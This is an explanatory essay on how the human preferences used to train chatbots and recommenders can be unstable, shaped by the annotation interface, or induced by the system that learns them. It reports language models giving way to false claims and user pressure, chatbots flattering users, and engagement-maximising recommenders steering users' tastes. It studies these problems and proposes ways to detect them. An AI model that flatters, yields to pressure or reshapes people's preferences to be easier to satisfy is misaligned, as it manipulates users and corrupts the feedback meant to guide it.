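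Replacing annotators with AI models would not clearly solve the problem. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Some models seemed to notice the false statement by rereading their own explanation. When their first reply gave a choice without reasons, four accepted the false statement much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure had a stronger effect. When the user said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way about 91% of the time. Newer models may respond differently.

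### Answers with no opinion behind them

Annotators can also give answers that do not reflect a preference even when nobody has influenced them. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to a survey question had little relation to the answers they gave to the same question months earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

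Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Ratings by one person of the same reply | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
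| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever is prominent at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A mistake in doing the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

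Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could reasonably have a preference about. If Zaller and Feldman are right about survey answers, unstable answers don't always mean the person has no opinion.

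In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of people's paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

These inconsistencies don't simply average out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily correct, because the limits of the scale could explain part of the difference in ratings between the two halves. Someone who rates nearly everything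 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting consistent people may also select people who give high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### What consistency checks miss

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking some questions twice, with the wording or order changed, and trusting answers more if they stay the same. They accept that this won't reveal when annotators understand a question differently from one another, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be as consistent as someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

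A preference that someone else has induced can pass the same tests if it has stabilized by the time the annotator starts work. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, false records still affected some political opinions a week later. A researcher who surveyed participants twice during that week could have gotten the same answer both times and counted it as reliable.

An influence can even make annotators look more consistent. Suppose that 30% of annotators always choose B because it is familiar, while the rest choose A 73.1% of the time, independently on each occasion. Without the influence, choice consistency, the share of pairs in which people pick the same option again, would be

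0.731² + 0.269² = 61%.

With the influence, the share of people who keep the same answer is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.61, or about 72%. If the developer removes everyone who changed their answer, the people who always choose B go from 30% of the sample to 41%. A then leads narrowly, with about 52%. If nobody had been influenced, the same filter would have given A 88%.

Large samples don't help researchers detect the effects of past exposure either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people judge advertisements in chatbot answers, split its data into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 out of 1, which is good evidence that the average preferences were not due to chance. But if all the annotators had seen the same kind of advertisement for years, both halves would reflect that equally. To detect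 this influence, researchers need a comparison group without the exposure, or answers from before it began.

### Interfaces that change the answer

The annotation page can influence what people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Participants learned the scoring rules and then compared pairs of short routes. One can judge a route by the points it has earned so far, or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones. A route that collects a few coins while going the wrong way does well by the first standard but badly by the second.

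Displaying either figure next to the routes moved people's choices towards the corresponding standard, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate the figure had a similar effect. The researchers also tried changing only the question. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices slightly closer to the first standard than people asked "Which path do you prefer?", with nine people per version. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In another version of the game, a question meant to encourage one standard moved people significantly towards a different one.

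Since the scoring rules stayed the same, people probably changed how they used the rules to choose, not what they valued. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a useful tool, because an algorithm learns better when people choose in the way it assumes. The wording result is tentative, because a few unusual people could produce a small difference between groups of nine. People who are asked about immediate outcomes are also answering a different question, so their answers should sometimes differ. A developer might wrongly treat the answers to both questions as measures of the same preference.

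The answer format also affects which preferences people report. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people expressed indifference more often when they ranked a list than when they rated single items or compared pairs. A developer who offers only pairs may therefore record preferences between things that people regard as equally good. Format can also affect how often people make mistakes, though perhaps only slightly. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts made errors in 12.8% of their judgements when comparing pairs and 10.8% when comparing groups.

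### When one answer is clearly better

A developer could reply that most of these problems concern close calls. If one chatbot answer is accurate and the other is nonsense, annotators will pick the accurate one however the page looks. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when the quality difference is clear. The formula also supports this, since a gap of 3 reverses only when nearly half of all choices follow B.

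*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Ten people compared chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of pairs where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model using only the "much better" judgements. These made up 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had expressed a preference, so getting a cleaner signal can mean discarding more than half of the data.

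The reply works best for tasks where quality is obvious, but developers can increasingly train models on those tasks without asking for people's opinions. RLHF remains important for matters such as tone, tact and what counts as harmful, where differences in preference between answers are often small. A wrong ranking does little harm if people like both answers almost equally, but the average difference can also be small because people disagree. If half of the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the learned difference will be close to zero, and a slight bias from a familiar phrase or a leading question can determine which half's preference the system learns.

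## What happens when the system that learns preferences also shapes them?

A familiar phrase may influence annotators by accident, but a recommender makes items familiar by choosing what people see again. It then learns from their reactions and may also show them a description of their tastes, so its data partly reflect its own earlier choices.

### Two songs

Suppose a woman would enjoy two new songs equally. A music service gives both a score of 0 and always plays the song with the higher score. It breaks the tie with a coin toss and plays song A. Hearing A makes her enjoy it slightly more, so she skips it less often. The service raises A's score and keeps playing it, so she never hears song B.

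If her liking for A follows Zajonc's curve and equals 0.25 × ln(*n* + 1) after *n* plays, ten plays add 0.6 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase matches Bornstein's average mere-exposure effect.

| Plays of A | Liking for A | Liking for B | Chance she would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 65% |

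After ten plays she really prefers A, but if the coin had landed the other way, she would prefer B by the same margin. The loop can also reverse a weak preference. If she had started with a 0.3-point preference for B, enough to choose it 57% of the time, three plays of A would have made her prefer A.

Boredom would eventually break the loop, but perhaps only after dozens of plays. If the service also displays a predicted rating, her own ratings will probably move part of the way towards it. An accurate prediction wouldn't push them any higher, but an outdated one could hide that she is getting tired of the song.

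If the service randomly picks which song to play first for each listener, the two songs will look equally popular overall. If it plays A first to everyone, A will look more popular, and a new service trained on these data will start its listeners on A too.

All this assumes that exposure increases liking, which it did not do for the faces Chow and colleagues used. But even if the woman's liking never changed, she would still ask for A more often than B, because she can't ask for a song she has never heard of.

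### Predicting and penalising the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that, unlike the music service, plan ahead. If a company trains a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period, the training rewards it for making users easier to satisfy. The recommender might, for example, move them towards topics with plenty of content, or towards strong tastes that produce more engagement than mild ones.

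The researchers propose that designers check for this before releasing a recommender. Designers would first train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model estimates how each user's preferences change, so designers can simulate the same users with a new recommender. They then compare the simulated preferences with two sets of "safe" ones: those that users had at the start, and those they would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. Finally, they can train the recommender to maximise

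engagement now + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences,

so that it gains less from items that appeal only to people whose tastes it has changed.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others. This gave recommenders a reason to move users there. One kind of recommender considered only the next choice, and the other planned ahead:

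| | Next choice only | Plans ahead | Next choice only, penalised | Plans ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, but the items users ended up with had no value by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the researchers call slight, though a company might disagree. The penalised recommenders' higher total is unsurprising, since they were trained to maximise it.

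In practice, designers can't observe users' true preferences. The researchers therefore used only their learned model of users to train the recommender that plans ahead. Its true total was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The model's estimates correctly ranked the version without the penalty as worse, but put its total at 7.17, about twice the true figure.

Real people may change in ways that the simulation leaves out. A random feed is a useful comparison, but it isn't neutral either, because it shows people more of whatever the catalogue has most of. We can't assume that people would endorse the tastes it gives them.

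### Eight ways to choose a goal

Penalising change requires a decision about which preferences to protect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined this problem in general terms. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that happens. In this paper the function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action at each step can change both the outside world and θ. The total to maximise is then

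R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step),

and designers have to decide which θ should judge each step.

Three examples show why it is difficult for a system to learn preferences that it also shapes. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if the system motivates him to become one, he will dislike the life. A third user clicks on misleading headlines and later loses trust in the service.

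Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, all of which fail in some case:

| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob, because his later enjoyment outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| The person's at the start | It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet |
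| Those the person would have had without the system | It can still make Derek a poet, and does not aim to improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | It often permits only inaction |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | It serves misleading headlines |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person's preferences |
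| All those the person could come to have, none of which may find the result worse than inaction | It often permits only inaction |

In the first row, Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. More generally, if changing someone's preferences lowers the reward by *C* once and then raises it by *g* at every later step, the change yields a net gain after *C*/*g* further steps. A system that plans only for the near future therefore has less incentive to make slow changes. But it also fails to account for slow harms, and Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

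If the music service's alternative to playing only A is a random mix of both songs, a listener who had heard B ten times would prefer the mix. The last rule therefore forbids playing only A, even to someone who likes the songs equally.

Retraining on fresh answers may not help either, because if the system has already changed Bob's preferences, he will sincerely ask for more of the same. The examples are simple and invented, so they show that each goal can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that designers know exactly how people's preferences change, which real designers would have to find out.

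### What happens with real people

The evidence so far comes from simulations and invented cases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested part of a loop on people, though it measured judgements rather than liking. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

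Fifty other people then did the task with this system. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the system's and could change theirs. Before working with the system, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answers on each trial were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block with the system and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the system's, so they were not just copying the answer on the screen. People who saw answers from other humans instead showed no significant increase.

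The system exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If 53% of answers are "sad" and nothing else helps to predict them, a system that always guesses "sad" is right 53% of the time, while one that guesses "sad" 53% of the time is right only about 50.2% of the time. Systems that learn tastes can exaggerate them in a similar way. For example, after one play, the woman would choose song A only 54% of the time, but the service plays it every time.

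People's beliefs about the source also affected their answers. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the system's answers came from a human, "more sad" answers rose to only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as coming from an AI, the figure reached 54.6%.

In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When then asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Availability could explain the increase, since the pictures may have made white male managers easier to bring to mind.

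An algorithm's influence can also be good. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by 25 points raised people's estimates by about two points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

These experiments don't show the "snowball effect" that the researchers describe, in which small errors keep growing. To show it, the researchers would have had to train a new system on the last group's answers and test whether the bias grew again. They also didn't test how long the changes lasted.

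Agudo and Matute's dating experiment came closer to finding an effect on liking, because showing some photographs more often affected whom people wanted to date. But the researchers had decided what to show in advance, and no system learned from the reactions. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that a chatbot's flattery made people trust, prefer and depend on the chatbot more, and made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people. Developers who train chatbots on those preferences would reward flattery. None of these experiments followed a full loop in which a system changed what people liked, learned from the change and then adjusted what it showed them.

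### Which preference should count?

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, Alice is protected from temptation and from an assistant that has talked her out of her concerns, but she also can't change her mind for good reasons. Ordering the food respects the person who has to live with the decision, but it rewards an assistant for producing preferences that are easy to satisfy.

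Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered an extreme version of this problem in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They argued that a very powerful machine designed to satisfy human desires might rewire people to be satisfied with lying on the ground, because this would be easier than building a world that suited their existing desires, which are inconsistent and conflict with other people's.

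Muehlhauser and Helm argue that people don't know their own desires, citing a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photos of two faces and were sometimes handed the one they had rejected. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because someone who is wrong about which face they picked may still know which one they like. Muehlhauser and Helm also treat everyone who didn't report the swap as confabulating, though some may have noticed and played along.

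Muehlhauser and Helm proposed using the preferences people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wanted to have, rather than their current or earlier preferences. This would let people's values improve and might remove some contradictions. But they acknowledge that nobody knows which method to use to work out these values, or whether different people's values would converge. People can also be misled when they reflect, since those who explain a false record of their opinion may persuade themselves to hold that opinion.

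In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose assistant should not treat any version of a person's preferences as its final target. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and those values sometimes don't settle which option is better. They propose that an assistant instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They think learning from preferences still suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

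For Alice, such a standard might require an assistant to remind her of her earlier request and forbid it from trying to weaken her concern about her health to make her easier to please. One user's drifting tastes wouldn't change the rule. But Hall and colleagues' experiments with moral statements suggest that people's views about what a good assistant should do can be influenced too. The people negotiating the standard would also have to decide how long Alice's first request should bind her, so they would face the same disagreement about earlier and later preferences.

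The proposal is still an improvement, because it lets people object to how a preference changed as well as to the result. Alice might accept a change that came from talking to her doctor but not one that came from an assistant's reassurance, even if she wanted the same meal in both cases. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can't directly represent such preferences about influence. A theory of authority is needed when an assistant changes someone's attitude to their health, though hardly when someone likes two songs equally.

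### What could break the loop?

The best-supported way to detect this kind of influence is to randomise what people see, as in the card trick, so that it depends on chance rather than their tastes. If the music service plays A ten times to half of its listeners and B ten times to the other half, the first group should choose A about 65% of the time and the second about 35%. Around 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. After a single play, the figures would be 54% and 46%, and the service would need about 520 people in each group. Randomising reduces listeners' enjoyment somewhat, but the service could limit it to a small share of plays.

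A record of each person's exposure is useful mainly when combined with randomisation. Without randomisation, the service can't tell whether someone likes a song because they have heard it often or has heard it often because they like it. Zajonc's data on vegetables had the same problem. The record will also miss songs that people hear elsewhere.

Asking people what they like before they see anything gives designers a baseline that the system has not influenced. But people may have no preference yet, and the mere-measurement studies found that asking a question can change later behaviour. The baseline is therefore more useful as a way to detect change than as a permanent instruction to the system.

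When designers ask people about their preferences again, it makes sense to hide their earlier answers and any predictions, since both can influence what people report. But hiding them doesn't undo influence that has already happened.

Asking the same question again won't detect an induced preference that has become stable, and waiting longer before asking helps with some influences more than others. Taya and colleagues' results suggest that a designer might avoid the effect of a false record by waiting two weeks. The answers might still reflect the effect of familiarity, which Bornstein found to be stronger after a delay.

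The evidence for deliberation is weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, which is reasonable when the main problem is haste. But people can spend that time defending a false record of their answers, and in Strandberg and colleagues' study, asking participants to explain their answers did not clearly protect them against such a record. Specific warnings may work better, since people in Vogel's online experiment missed far fewer swaps when they were told to expect false results. Glickman and Sharot suggest that making people aware of an AI's bias might similarly reduce its influence, but they did not test this.
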